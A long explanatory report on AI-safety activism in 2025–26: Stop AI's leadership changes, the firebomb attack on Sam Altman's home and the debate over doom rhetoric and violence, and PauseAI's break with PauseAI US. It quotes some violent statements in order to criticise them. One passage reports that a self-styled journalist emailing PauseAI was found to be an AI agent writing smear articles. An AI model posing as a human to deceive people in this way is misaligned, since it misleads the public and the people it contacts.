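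Hall was willing to host a protest that used much of Stop AI's old message. The event page, *Next Stop AI Protest at OpenAI*, lists him as host and has the slogan "Close OpenAI!" An older Stop AI slogan began the same way but continued "or We're All Gonna Die!" The page still relies on the danger of extinction, quoting the 19% figure from the survey of AI researchers, a 50% estimate from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and a 99.99% estimate from Roman Yampolskiy. The Wall Street Journal, in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* (2026), gives Hinton's estimate as 10% to 20%, so Stop AI had picked a high one. The page lists 42 people as having attended. It is undated and may come from the months before the break, when Hall was already a member.

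The group changed most clearly in how it spoke about the people building AI. Its last public event of 2025, "A Vigil for Humanity", took place at San Francisco City Hall rather than at an AI company. Members held lanterns, warned about extinction, and then prayed for the protection of every human life, including those of AI company employees. "We think their lives are sacred and important too," one of them said. Kirchner had wanted people who build superintelligence tried for attempted murder. The vigil was much gentler, but Morgan describes its tone as sombre, and it included little about the better future Hall had promised to discuss.

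In early 2026 Kaufmyn told Morgan that Stop AI was talking much more about autonomous weapons, surveillance, job losses and AI's use of resources, alongside the risk of extinction. She thought scepticism about AI could unite people with many different concerns. Stop AI had already raised everyday harms before the break. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* quotes a 2025 post from the group that began "OpenAI is threatening our jobs, our lives, and our loved ones' lives." Giving these harms more emphasis made the message broader but not necessarily more hopeful, since most of them are bleak too.

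The general strike seems to have remained an idea. Kaufmyn told Morgan that her goal for the group was to get people from every walk of life to stand up to billionaires, and mentioned civil disobedience and hunger strikes as ways to do it.

### Stop AI without its founders

Stop AI spent the winter trying to understand what had happened and how to prevent a repeat. The organisers had mentors from Extinction Rebellion, which practises "regenerative culture", its term for looking after relationships within a group so that members can keep campaigning. Kaufmyn said that Stop AI wanted to strengthen its internal culture first so that it could then reach more people outside the movement. Meanwhile, protests became less reliable. Morgan planned to attend one at OpenAI's headquarters, but the organisers cancelled it.

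The group's leadership also changed. Levy called Hall the "interim leader" three days after Kirchner disappeared, and KALW still called him the leader in January 2026, but by April five people shared the role. One of them, Valerie Sizemore, told Goldman that nonviolent organising had become more important after the attack on Altman's home because it would "give people something other than violence to do". Her reasoning resembles the case for a strike, which also holds that frightened people need a task. Hall wanted a task that would stop superintelligence, whereas the one Sizemore described would also keep people from doing harm.

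In its post that month, Stop AI said its current leadership was committed to nonviolence "in both actions and statements". It had called itself nonviolent from the start, but the commitment about statements suggests that its leaders had come to see the group's language as part of the problem. They were still willing to demonstrate, and in March the group had joined a San Francisco protest called "Stop the AI Race".

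Kaufmyn meanwhile still faced charges from Stop AI's old strategy of blockades and trials. On 9 June 2026 the San Francisco District Attorney announced in *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026) that a jury had convicted her over the blockade of 22 February 2025. The police had told the protesters that they could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, but the protesters refused. The jury found her guilty of trespassing, unlawful assembly, refusing to disperse and interfering with a business, although KQED notes that the protest took place on a Saturday, when OpenAI's offices were closed. Stop AI had promised that the trial would be the first in history to ask a jury of ordinary people about extinction from AI, but if the jurors considered that danger, they did not accept it as an excuse.

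Kirchner was still missing when Morgan wrote about him in February 2026 and when Goldman did in April. In July, Kahan (2026) still treated his disappearance as unsolved in a Hebrew-language article for the Israeli news site ynet, under a headline about activists preparing for war. Kahan drew on the Wall Street Journal report, which described Kirchner as "an intense 27-year-old activist". Eight months after he left Stop AI, newspapers were still using him to introduce the movement to their readers, while Hall's plan for a more hopeful message had attracted much less attention.

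## The attack on Sam Altman's home and the question of violence

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, setting fire to an outside gate but injuring nobody. Less than an hour later, a man threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters three miles away, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old community college student from Spring, Texas.

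Federal prosecutors allege that Moreno-Gama travelled to California to kill Altman. They say he was carrying a document in which he called for the killing of AI executives and investors and wrote of "our impending extinction". The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) lists two charges, attempted destruction of property with explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carry maximum sentences of 20 and 10 years respectively. California prosecutors also charged him with attempted murder, attempted arson and attempted criminal threats, which could bring a life sentence. The Associated Press (2026) reported that he pleaded not guilty in the state court on 5 May.

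His public defender, Diamond Ward, said he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger of AI. She blamed "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm", and in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) she called the case "a property crime at best". His parents said his mental health problems were recent and that he had never harmed anyone.

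By July, Ward was saying that he had been suffering from acute psychosis. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment instead of standing trial, but that the defence was not seeking it at that point. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

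### His contact with PauseAI and Stop AI

Moreno-Gama had posted on PauseAI's Discord server, a chat forum that anyone can join. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he joined about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages, but he had no role in the organisation and attended none of its events. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, though moderators found one ambiguous and gave him a warning. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as is usual after a ban, but stopped when PauseAI realised that investigators might need them.

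Goldman quotes a message from December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." A volunteer urging people to write to Congress could have used the same words, though they look sinister after the attack.

He also joined Stop AI's public forum, where he introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Stop AI says he stopped posting several months before the attack, when someone told him yes. Both groups enforced their rules. Such rules keep members from encouraging each other to commit violence, but they can also silence someone whom other members might have talked out of it.

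Both groups condemned the attack. The CEO of the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest funder, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI also argued that movements like its own prevent violence. Without them, it said, there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", with nobody to urge restraint.

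That is plausible, but by PauseAI's own account Moreno-Gama never joined its peaceful campaigns, though he could have at any time in those two years. A movement may restrain the people who take part in it much more than those who only read its forum. It is also not certain that he acted alone. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout for him. The call alone is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

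### How talk of extinction could lead to violence

Two people close to Stop AI have described how a belief in imminent extinction could make someone dangerous. Émile Torres says that if everyone is about to die, almost any measure that might prevent it can seem justified. Remmelt Ellen says that living in constant dread can push some people to act irrationally.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* compares the reasoning about stakes to the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. The piece suggests that a radicalised young man who expects superintelligence to kill everyone might see burning down an executive's house as "the lesser of two evils".

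But to reach that conclusion from a belief in extinction, he would also have to believe that particular people are to blame, that peaceful methods will fail in the time left, and that violence would work.

Some activists have encouraged the first two of these further beliefs. Stop AI's members called AI executives murderers and said humanity had one to three years left. Techdirt quotes a post from September 2024 in which Guido Reichstadter wrote that if people took precautions proportional to the danger, many AGI developers "would have a bullet put through their head". Reichstadter has otherwise insisted on nonviolence, but this post goes far beyond warning that everyone may die. KRDO, a television station that carried CNN's report on the attack, says Stop AI attributed the removal of its two founders to "provocative statements regarding violence".

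The belief that violence would work is the easiest to dispute. Companies in several countries are building advanced AI, and an attack on one executive would be very unlikely to stop them. When Sam Kirchner disappeared in 2025, the podcaster John Sherman publicly begged him not to hurt anyone, warning that violence "would fail miserably, with terrible consequences for the movement." So someone who expects extinction can still reject violence on practical as well as moral grounds.

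Ellen's version does not depend on any of this reasoning, because a person in a panic may act without weighing the consequences. It also fits Ward's account of the attack better than Torres's version does. But the FBI called the attack "planned, targeted and extremely serious", and prosecutors describe a document that gives reasons for killing. Neither rules out psychosis, since people with delusions can make plans.

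### Weiss-Blatt's criticism of PauseAI US

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the communication researcher who wrote the Techdirt article, had been warning about violence since at least December 2024. That month she asked on Twitter whether Stop AI was "creating the next Unabomber", a reference to Ted Kaczynski, whose bombing campaign against modern technology lasted nearly 20 years. After the attack on Altman's home, she also criticised PauseAI US and its director, Holly Elmore.

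Weiss-Blatt cited as evidence the 2024 documentary with Elmore's bleak sign. She said Elmore also urges activists in the film to understand how soon extinction might come. She told Goldman that Elmore is "never advocating violence, but is raising the stakes about doom". She thinks apocalyptic talk can radicalise young and anxious people who are looking for a purpose, even if nobody tells them to hurt anyone.

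Elmore replied that her group had "no reason to think that this person had much to do with us". She pointed out that the Discord server belonged to the global network and was separate from the channels PauseAI US uses to organise. This answers the claim that Moreno-Gama was one of her activists, but it does not answer Weiss-Blatt's main criticism, because a public message can influence people who never join the group that spreads it.

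But if public warnings are to blame, the activists share that blame with the people they oppose. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, argues that technology leaders have often been the first to tell apocalyptic stories about AI. Altman once said that if humanity gets AI wrong, "it could be lights out for all of us," so someone worried about extinction could have got the idea from him, from PauseAI or from a bestselling book.

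### How activists reply

Ellen knows many people who expect extinction soon and would never consider violence. That belief may still raise the risk of violence, just as smoking causes lung cancer although most smokers never get it.

PauseAI US points to its vetting of volunteers and signs, which Elmore says is meant to keep extreme views out of the group. In its November 2025 statement, reproduced with WIRED's report, it said it also bans exaggerated or figurative language that someone could take for a threat, because its mission is to deliver "a moral message, never a threat". These rules apply to its volunteers and the people at its protests, but Moreno-Gama never got far enough to be vetted.

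PauseAI later responded by putting more emphasis on hope. In *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, it acknowledged that some people feel "deeply disempowered", have lost faith in democracy and may at worst turn to violence. It said that it offers "a vision of hope" alongside its warnings, and that its members are "not so-called doomers", because they think a pause is achievable.

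If despair about peaceful methods is one cause of violence, this reply is sensible, and it gives activists a reason besides persuading the public to prefer a hopeful message. They don't have to agree on the chance of extinction to accept it, because someone can think extinction very likely and still think that lawful protest has the best chance of preventing it.

Another reply is that a warning can be true even if someone misuses it. If AI could kill everyone, keeping quiet because one listener might react violently would leave everyone in greater danger. This is unlikely to persuade Weiss-Blatt, who calls the fears "imagined" and so sees little benefit in the warnings to justify the risk of violence. The two sides disagree about rhetoric partly because they disagree about how likely extinction is.

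Even if the danger is real, activists can choose how to describe it. They can say that AI might kill everyone without naming a year or calling an engineer a murderer. Abrams wants AI leaders to be open about the risks while avoiding "doomerism", but a factual warning from someone who thinks the evidence points to extinction will still be frightening.

### Who benefits from the accusation

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that, after the attack, some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence. AI companies and their investors would benefit if lawmakers came to see those critics as extremists.

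In February, two months before the attack on Altman's home, PauseAI received an email from a "Michael Chen", who said he was writing about "escalating anti-AI radicalism" for a news site run by a publication called Acutus. According to PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*, the outlet Model Republic found that Chen was an AI agent and that humans appeared to have written only three of the site's 94 articles. After the attack, the site accused safety advocates of "anti-technology extremism". Model Republic identified OpenAI as the site's likely backer.

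PauseAI is not neutral, and it has not proved its claim that OpenAI "likely" paid for the site. Even if OpenAI did pay, the site's accusation could still be correct. Torres and Ellen had good reason to protect Stop AI's reputation, yet both saw a danger in apocalyptic thinking.

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it is easy to confuse groups that want regulation or a pause with those that want to destroy technology by force. He thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of protest groups. He also sees a danger in ignoring them, citing the Luddites, 19th-century English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about machinery.

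### What two cases can show

Critics of the movement rely mainly on the cases of Kirchner and Moreno-Gama. Both were young men who feared extinction and had some contact with protest groups. Kirchner helped found Stop AI and spread its message for more than a year, but nobody has accused him of attacking an AI company. Moreno-Gama was on the edge of the movement and faces charges over an actual attack. No court has yet found either man guilty of violence.

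More importantly, people noticed these two men because of their alleged violence, so their cases cannot show how many others hold the same beliefs and remain peaceful. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. That would be around 100 million adults, very few of whom ever attack anyone. The comparison is imperfect because many religious believers expect salvation after the end, while people who expect AI to kill everyone usually have no such comfort.

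Abrams's evidence for a link comes from other extremist movements. The Islamic State used a vision of the apocalypse to justify its brutality and recruit followers, while white supremacists who want to hasten society's collapse have attacked people and infrastructure. But these movements also approved of violence or even ordered it. They are evidence that belief in an approaching apocalypse can help a violent group justify itself, but much weaker evidence about people who hear about extinction from a group that forbids violence.

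Abrams's closest example is the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat and accepted violence as a way to stop it. But City Journal, which is critical of AI activists, concluded that the killings seemed to come from petty grievances or psychosis rather than from AI activism.

Transformer cites climate activism as counterevidence. Activists have warned the public of an existential danger for decades, and oil executives have not faced the violence one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people. This is a fair objection to the strongest version of the claim, though few climate campaigners told people they would probably die within three years.

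Fear of extinction is not the only motive for violence over AI. According to the Wall Street Journal report posted on Slashdot, an unknown attacker fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilman in April 2026 and left a note reading "no data centers". After the attack on Altman's home, Transformer found people joking approvingly about it on Reddit and Instagram, while people in AI safety quickly condemned it. Many of those joking seemed to resent rich executives more than they feared superintelligence. A group that switched its message from extinction to everyday harms might still attract violent people.

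To test the claim properly, researchers would need to compare people who have heard warnings of extinction with similar people who have not. Attacks are so rare that even a very large study might find none in either group. In an experiment, researchers could instead show people different messages and ask them whether violence is justified, but many people who approve of violence in a questionnaire would never commit it.

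It would help to know when Moreno-Gama became ill. Before the attack he told journalists making the podcast *The Last Invention* that AI "would likely lead to the end of the human race". He had joined PauseAI's server about two years earlier, and his parents describe his illness as recent, so his concern about AI probably came first. His fear may have contributed to the illness, or the illness may have turned a long-standing and peaceful concern into violence. Medical evidence at a trial might help show which is more likely.

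### Predictions with dates

Ellen also worries about activists who predict when disaster will come. If the date passes and everyone is still alive, the public may laugh at the movement and ignore its later warnings, even if the danger has grown.

Stop AI has already given its critics an example of a warning that seems to have failed. According to Techdirt, the group warned on its original website that training any model with more than 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations risked recursive self-improvement (AI systems building ever more capable AI systems) and then doom. OpenAI had used roughly a hundred times as many to train GPT-4 before Stop AI existed. The group later dropped the claim. Humanity's survival did not strictly refute it, because it described a risk and not a certainty, but few readers are likely to make that distinction.

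The group's deadline of one to three years has the same weakness. It also makes violence slightly easier to justify, because someone who thinks there are only months left has less reason to wait for an election or a treaty. PauseAI's recommended wording, that there is a significant chance AI will go wrong "soon", is safer, although listeners will eventually tire of that too. Activists can also quote the dates that AI companies give for their plans instead of making their own forecasts, so that if a company misses its date, people can ridicule the company rather than the activists.

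### The Center for AI Safety and John Sherman

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, had to decide what rhetoric it would accept from its own staff. It hired Sherman, an award-winning journalist, to turn those risks into "a kitchen-table conversation for people across the country", according to its announcement, *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*. Transformer reports that they parted ways a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of a podcast in which he said that the "proper reaction" to the AI race would be for people to go to the companies' labs and "burn them down."

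The Center said the "connotation" of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that once people learned companies were risking their lives, the reasonable reaction would be to shut AI down.

Some people on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the Center had given in too easily. The pseudonymous dirk, in *dirk's quick takes*, argued that Sherman had only said what the public would do if it understood the danger, and that parting with him made the complaints look valid. Another user thought the Center should not have hired him if it was going to fire him for this. But dirk's defence does not account for the word "proper", which makes Sherman's sentence sound like approval rather than a forecast. Sherman's own explanation is more believable, though someone who heard only the clip would not have known what he meant.

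The Center objected to a sentence that seemed to endorse arson, not to warnings of catastrophe, which are central to its own work. PauseAI US would presumably have rejected the same sentence on a protest sign. Both organisations allow very gloomy messages as long as nobody could mistake them for a call to violence.

After Kirchner disappeared, Sherman deleted a podcast interview with Kirchner and the documentary featuring Elmore, which had drawn about 60,000 views. Transformer notes that Sherman still describes AI in intense and exaggerated terms, but he now says the task is less to persuade people that superintelligence is bad than "that they can make a difference."

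## PauseAI's break with PauseAI US in 2026

In early September 2026, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told supporters by email that PauseAI "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". The two groups already had separate staff and leaders, but they shared a name, and some people assumed that Holly Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, spoke for both.

The dispute was about how activists should talk about the people who build AI. PauseAI wrote, "We do not attack their character. We do not make humans the problem." It was willing to criticise their actions, but considered attacks on their character incompatible with nonviolence. Goldman reported that nonviolence had been a pressing subject for protest groups since the attack on Sam Altman's home in April. PauseAI also argued that personal drama and shaming could not sustain a broad movement. It thought that people working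 on AI safety were starting to support a pause, and it wanted to make that easy for them.

PauseAI and PauseAI US quarrelled over blame and tone, but they say much the same about the danger. In its profile on a volunteering site, PauseAI US cites surveys of AI researchers that put the chance of human extinction at 1 in 6. PauseAI quotes a similar estimate by Geoffrey Hinton. Both groups want an international treaty to pause work on the most advanced AI, and both welcome people who worry about AI for other reasons.

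### PauseAI's plan for a movement

PauseAI had explained its strategy earlier that summer in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. In it, Matilda da Rui and Fournes describe an imaginary member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on AI, more or less believes it, and does nothing, because acting would mean confronting a fast-growing industry and no voters are asking her to. A real member of the parliament, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with the group at its Brussels conference in February but asked for more public support.

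Da Rui and Fournes argue that fatalism is one reason voters stay quiet. People who assume that nobody can stop the AI race don't try to stop it. Politicians then feel no pressure and leave the companies alone, and the race continues. Da Rui and Fournes call this "a powerful self-fulfilling prophecy" and see the same pattern between countries, where American politicians who insist that China will never stop give China a reason to keep going.

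The argument is right that a pause will almost certainly not happen if everyone gives up. But refusing to give up may not be enough, because the companies would still have a great deal of money at stake and governments would still distrust each other. Da Rui and Fournes accept this. They list five conditions for a pause and say PauseAI can help with three: visible public demand, political will in several major powers, and an organisation ready to take advantage of a sudden crisis. They mostly leave the other two, agreement among elites and a workable treaty design, to experts and policy groups.

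They also have an explanation for why worried people keep quiet. Someone choosing a restaurant to impress a date may pick a crowded, ordinary one over an empty one with a wonderful reputation, because if the meal is bad, at least everyone else made the same mistake. A politician who speaks out early about AI similarly risks being wrong alone, and that risk is much smaller once enough respectable people have spoken.

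This is why PauseAI wants its protests to be "solution-oriented and mainstream-coded". The protests are meant to show politicians how many ordinary voters care, and to show those voters that others share their concern. Angry insults would undermine this, because a cautious lawyer or civil servant might not want to be seen in that crowd.

The paper also cites research suggesting that the wording of a message may matter less than activists think. In 1986 the sociologist Doug McAdam studied people who had applied to join Freedom Summer, a dangerous campaign for Black voting rights in Mississippi in 1964. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in having organised before and in knowing other participants, not in how strongly they believed in the cause. Because all the applicants were already convinced, the study doesn't show what convinces people in the first place. But it suggests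 that neither a frightening nor a hopeful message will bring many people to a protest unless someone they know is going too.

### What PauseAI had built

PauseAI said that it had spent less than $600,000 since its founding in 2023, and that the Future of Life Institute had spent $17 million in 2024 alone. PauseAI also reported having groups in more than 15 countries and about 200 people applying to volunteer each month. Its French chapter had over a hundred paying members and its own paid staff.

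Only a handful of people came to PauseAI's first protest, in May 2023. In February 2026 about 300 marched through London in what da Rui and Fournes call the largest AI-safety protest to date, though that is still a small march by London standards. *One year of PauseAI UK* records that PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a group focused on AI's everyday harms.

Accounts of what followed the London march also differ. Da Rui and Fournes write that at a citizens' assembly afterwards, people who had come because of present-day harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". An attendee replied that this did not happen. People sat at tables of about eight and listed their worries, and nobody seemed to change their mind. The organisers had agreed before the march to call for a pause.

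The same person complained that PauseAI's speaker that day had not mentioned extinction. That is awkward for a group that promises in its statement of values, "We do not sugarcoat our message to make it more palatable." The emphasis on extinction seems to vary by country. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that half of its recruits were much less interested in extinction than in other problems with AI, but said the group always brought its conversations with politicians back to extinction.

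A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI-safety organisation, disputed the claim that politicians need public pressure before they will act, pointing out that the American government had banned an AI model called Fable without any visible public demand. PauseAI conceded that governments sometimes act on their own, but argued that one president can undo another's overnight decision. A treaty would have to outlast several governments, so it would need voters who cared about it.

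### Elmore's case for condemnation

Elmore knows many of the people she criticises. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she says she was a leader in effective altruism for a decade, organising at Harvard and working at the research group Rethink Priorities. She lost that job, and eventually "a community I loved", because she campaigned for a pause. She largely stopped posting on the movement's forum after its moderators reprimanded her for being upset that many of its members were "the problem".

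In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a well-known researcher at one of the main funders of AI safety work, announced that he was joining Anthropic. Elmore's response, quoted in *The moral critic of the AI industry*, was "Sellout." On X she later wrote, "It's wrong to work for the AI companies and it's wrong to defend them." She also considered it wrong to have friends with a stake in the companies' work. She said there was no "right" way to deliver the criticism, since people reject it because they are doing wrong.

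According to a critic who had read one of her essays, she argued that humanity is in an emergency and that polite criticism is too easy to ignore. She also argued that an angry confrontation can be the first step towards someone changing their mind, and that publicly calling people out brings in donations and recruits. The critic did not find these arguments decisive.

Before the break, Alvaro Cuba, one of PauseAI US's three employees, defended Elmore in the comments on the strategy paper. He said that people who announce a new job at an AI company get almost nothing but praise on social media, so some scepticism is useful. He said he would blame the sales and design teams as well as the researchers, since all of them could find other work. He also said that the group's top priority was sending volunteers to meet congressional staff, not Elmore's posts. But Elmore had written that her posts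 "do represent the worldview PauseAI US is trying to evince", which made it hard to treat them as a private matter.

Some of Elmore's targets work on AI safety themselves. Dave Kasten said she had repeatedly attacked him for attending a conference where Anthropic employees were present, and had compared him to a supporter of slavery. At least one reader of their exchange thought she had taken seriously a post that Kasten says was a joke, and that he had seemed to be siding with the AI companies.

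Kasten had asked both groups to object to her attacks, and said they had refused. When da Rui and Fournes published their strategy paper, which mentions PauseAI US mainly to say it is a separate organisation, he accused them of leaving out an important part of their history. Da Rui asked for a few days to prepare a proper answer. The September email may have been part of that answer, though PauseAI has not said that Kasten's complaint led to it.

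Elmore's claim about recruits is the easiest part of her case to test, but nobody seems to have counted them. The anecdotes conflict. Caleb Biddulph read her posts for a while, found much in them appealing and considered donating to PauseAI US. A sympathiser in Britain was reluctant to join PauseAI's British group, assuming that PauseAI approved of Elmore's hostility. Anyone counting would also have to consider who joins, because condemnation might attract a few very committed activists while driving away the lawyers and civil servants PauseAI hopes to reach.

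### Judging people and judging what they do

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose warnings are among the bleakest in the movement, supported the break. He wrote that in PauseAI's position he would be "frantic to sever ties with PauseAI US" and would probably change his organisation's name to do it, but said he was not endorsing every reason PauseAI gave.

Many others who disliked Elmore's behaviour also objected to PauseAI's reasons. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, called it absurd to treat an attack on someone's character as a kind of violence. People have to judge each other's character to decide whom to trust, and Ngo thought a movement that refuses to do so will be unable to recognise people acting in bad faith. Another commenter said that people's actions are some of the best evidence of their character, so a rule that allows criticism of actions but not of character makes little sense.

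A related objection was that PauseAI had identified the wrong fault. If an activist kept exaggerating the danger of present-day AI, it would make more sense to ask for accuracy than to ban dramatic statements. By the same reasoning, if Elmore had misjudged Kasten, PauseAI should have said so. The email rarely quoted Elmore, so readers could not easily tell which of her statements PauseAI objected to.

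The link between insults and nonviolence is weak if it means that insults are themselves violent, but stronger if it means that they can lead to violence. Blaming particular people is one of the steps from fearing extinction to accepting violence. But nobody has connected Elmore's criticism of AI company staff to an attack.

One of PauseAI's defenders compared the rule to marriage counsellors' advice that a couple can often recover from complaints about what one of them did, but rarely once one has decided the other is a bad person. The comparison fits people PauseAI still hopes to win over, such as a safety researcher at Anthropic with doubts about the job. It fits less well for an executive who has already heard the arguments and carried on.

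The most practical suggestion was that individuals, but not organisations, should judge people's character. An organisation can state facts that anyone can check, such as that OpenAI's board had the power to fire Sam Altman and that he remained in charge after it used that power. Members can then decide whether to trust him. When an organisation calls someone wicked, its supporters tend to repeat the judgement without knowing the person. The rule would let Elmore say what she likes in her own name, but not on behalf of PauseAI US.

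Another question was how much blame an AI company's employees deserve. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and has organised a protest with Elmore, said she often reasons in her posts that because advanced AI is likely to kill everyone soon, a person helping to build it is doing something very wrong and is a bad person. Shapira accepts this conclusion in many cases, but he told Elmore that she sometimes condemns people without explaining her reasons well enough for a neutral reader to follow.

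One commenter replied to Shapira that the last step works only if people know that what they are doing is wrong. Plenty of engineers sincerely think the danger is small, and others think AI will be safer if careful people build it. They may be deceiving themselves, as the commenter suspected, but an outsider cannot easily tell self-deception from an honest mistake. It is therefore much easier to show that a job is harmful than to show that the person doing it is bad.

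### Trials for AI developers

The argument became most heated over what should happen to AI developers if the movement wins. In a blog post, Elmore had imagined a disaster that turns the public against AI without killing everyone. "What happens to those responsible?" she asked. Her model was the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders after the Second World War, and she pointed out that those defendants had also argued that they had broken no existing law. The subject came up again on 30 July 2026 in a conversation between Elmore and the writer Robert Wright, one part of which was titled "Are AI builders 'just following orders'?" (Nonzero, 2026).

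One commenter thought the demand for trials came close to calling for violence, because the Allies executed some of the men they convicted. Another thought that a safety researcher inside an AI company might write a paper that PauseAI could show to politicians, but probably not for a group that wanted to put that researcher on trial.

Oliver Habryka, whom Stop AI had insulted in the past, agreed with Elmore on this point. He argued that if AI developers are endangering everyone on Earth, courts should decide whether they have committed a crime, and that asking for a trial is the opposite of asking for violence. He did not want new laws that punished people retroactively. He thought existing laws against reckless endangerment might be enough, and that everyone should accept the verdict if a court disagreed.

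The best reply was about strategy. An executive who expects prison after a pause has a strong reason to prevent one, while a promise not to prosecute past work might persuade some people to stop building. But people who had knowingly risked billions of lives would then go unpunished, which Habryka found hard to accept.

Stop AI had already softened its language about AI developers after the departure of Sam Kirchner, who also wanted them put on trial. PauseAI's email was a similar move toward softer language, though PauseAI had always been the milder group.

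### Good cop, bad cop

Some people thought the movement could use both approaches. One commenter suggested a deal in which Elmore would give the name PauseAI US to PauseAI, start her own organisation with a more combative name, and be about 10% more careful about whom she criticised. This would let PauseAI play good cop and Elmore bad cop.

This relies on the radical flank effect, which is how a movement's radical groups affect support for its moderate ones. Radicals may make moderates look reasonable, or they may give the whole cause a bad name. Shapira thinks Elmore has had a good effect on him, because seeing her go further than anyone else made him feel freer to criticise AI developers.

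On its fundraising page, PauseAI US makes a similar case for its main demand. It expects to do most of its good by "moving the Overton window", the range of ideas that people consider acceptable, so that more moderate safety measures become possible, rather than by winning a treaty. The radical element in this argument is the demand for a pause, which PauseAI shares. Elmore's supporters extend the argument to her tone, but that needs separate evidence.

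Research gives the idea some support. The sociologist Herbert Haines found that outside donations to moderate American civil rights organisations rose in the 1960s as more radical groups became prominent. The timing fits a positive radical flank effect, though donors may also have been responding to the movement's wider success. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the effect more directly in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). In two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate change, people supported a moderate group more when the movement also included a group that used radical tactics, such as destroying property. The moderates seemed less extreme by comparison. A group with extreme aims but ordinary tactics did not have this effect.

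These results are hard to apply to Elmore. Her tactics are lawful and her aims are the same as PauseAI's, so she is radical only in how she talks about people, which the experiments did not test. When Shapira made his case, someone asked whether there was any evidence and said that harsh moral condemnation did not seem to have worked well for animal rights campaigners. Shapira could offer only his own observations.

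Participants in the experiments could also tell which group was which. People who think PauseAI and PauseAI US are the same organisation cannot find PauseAI reasonable by comparison.

PauseAI does not object to radicals in principle. Its strategy paper draws on the activist Bill Moyer, who thought a successful movement needs four kinds of people: ordinary citizens who understand the problem, organisers who bring them together, reformers who work inside institutions, and rebels who force the issue onto the public agenda. Da Rui and Fournes want PauseAI to be the organiser. They write that all the roles need each other, including "radical activists that stretch the Overton window", but they refuse to ally with anyone they expect to encourage violence. On this view, Elmore could be useful as a rebel, so long as nobody thought she was speaking for PauseAI.

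### One name and little money

Months before the email, a commenter on the strategy paper had warned that, despite any disclaimer, whatever one group did would reflect on the other until one of them changed its name. After the break, some people wanted PauseAI to change its name, since it could not control what PauseAI US called itself. Others thought this would reward Elmore by leaving her with a name that PauseAI had made known in more than a dozen countries.

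Money may also have been a factor in the break. One commenter alleged that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds work on existential risk, had refused to fund PauseAI under a very broad ban on anything resembling a call for violence, and that anger at PauseAI US had contributed to the refusal. Neither the fund nor PauseAI seems to have confirmed this. If this is true, PauseAI had a financial reason to distance itself from Elmore and to describe the dispute in terms of nonviolence. Its objections could still have been sincere, and others, including Kasten, had similar ones.

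The break left PauseAI without a partner in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are. One reader of the strategy paper had already said that their main reason for not donating was that PauseAI had no groups in the US or China, and that public pressure in Britain or France would do less to bring about a treaty. A volunteer in Australia replied that the Australian government could put some pressure on the US and China, but guessed that the chance of a treaty was still well below 50%. PauseAI hopes to start groups in Asia, and its email invited Americans to keep working with it.

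In the strategy paper, da Rui and Fournes said PauseAI's money would run out in October 2026. It needed $300,000 a year to keep its small executive team, and about $1 million a year to grow as planned. In the comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, PauseAI said a new donation should keep it going for two more months, which would take it to about December. If the money ran out after that, it planned to go back to being run by volunteers. On 25 November Gates wrote that grassroots groups needed more funding within "weeks, not months".

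## "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" and the case for blunt warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky backed PauseAI when it broke with Holly Elmore over insults, but he has never objected to frightening people. On 16 September 2025, he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became the movement's best-known gloomy message. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares described it as concise, at about 60,000 words, and meant for a broad audience. A New York Times profile of Yudkowsky that week, which Currier (2025) reposted, begins with the reporter's first meeting with him. Yudkowsky put the chance that AI would kill the reporter at 99.5%.

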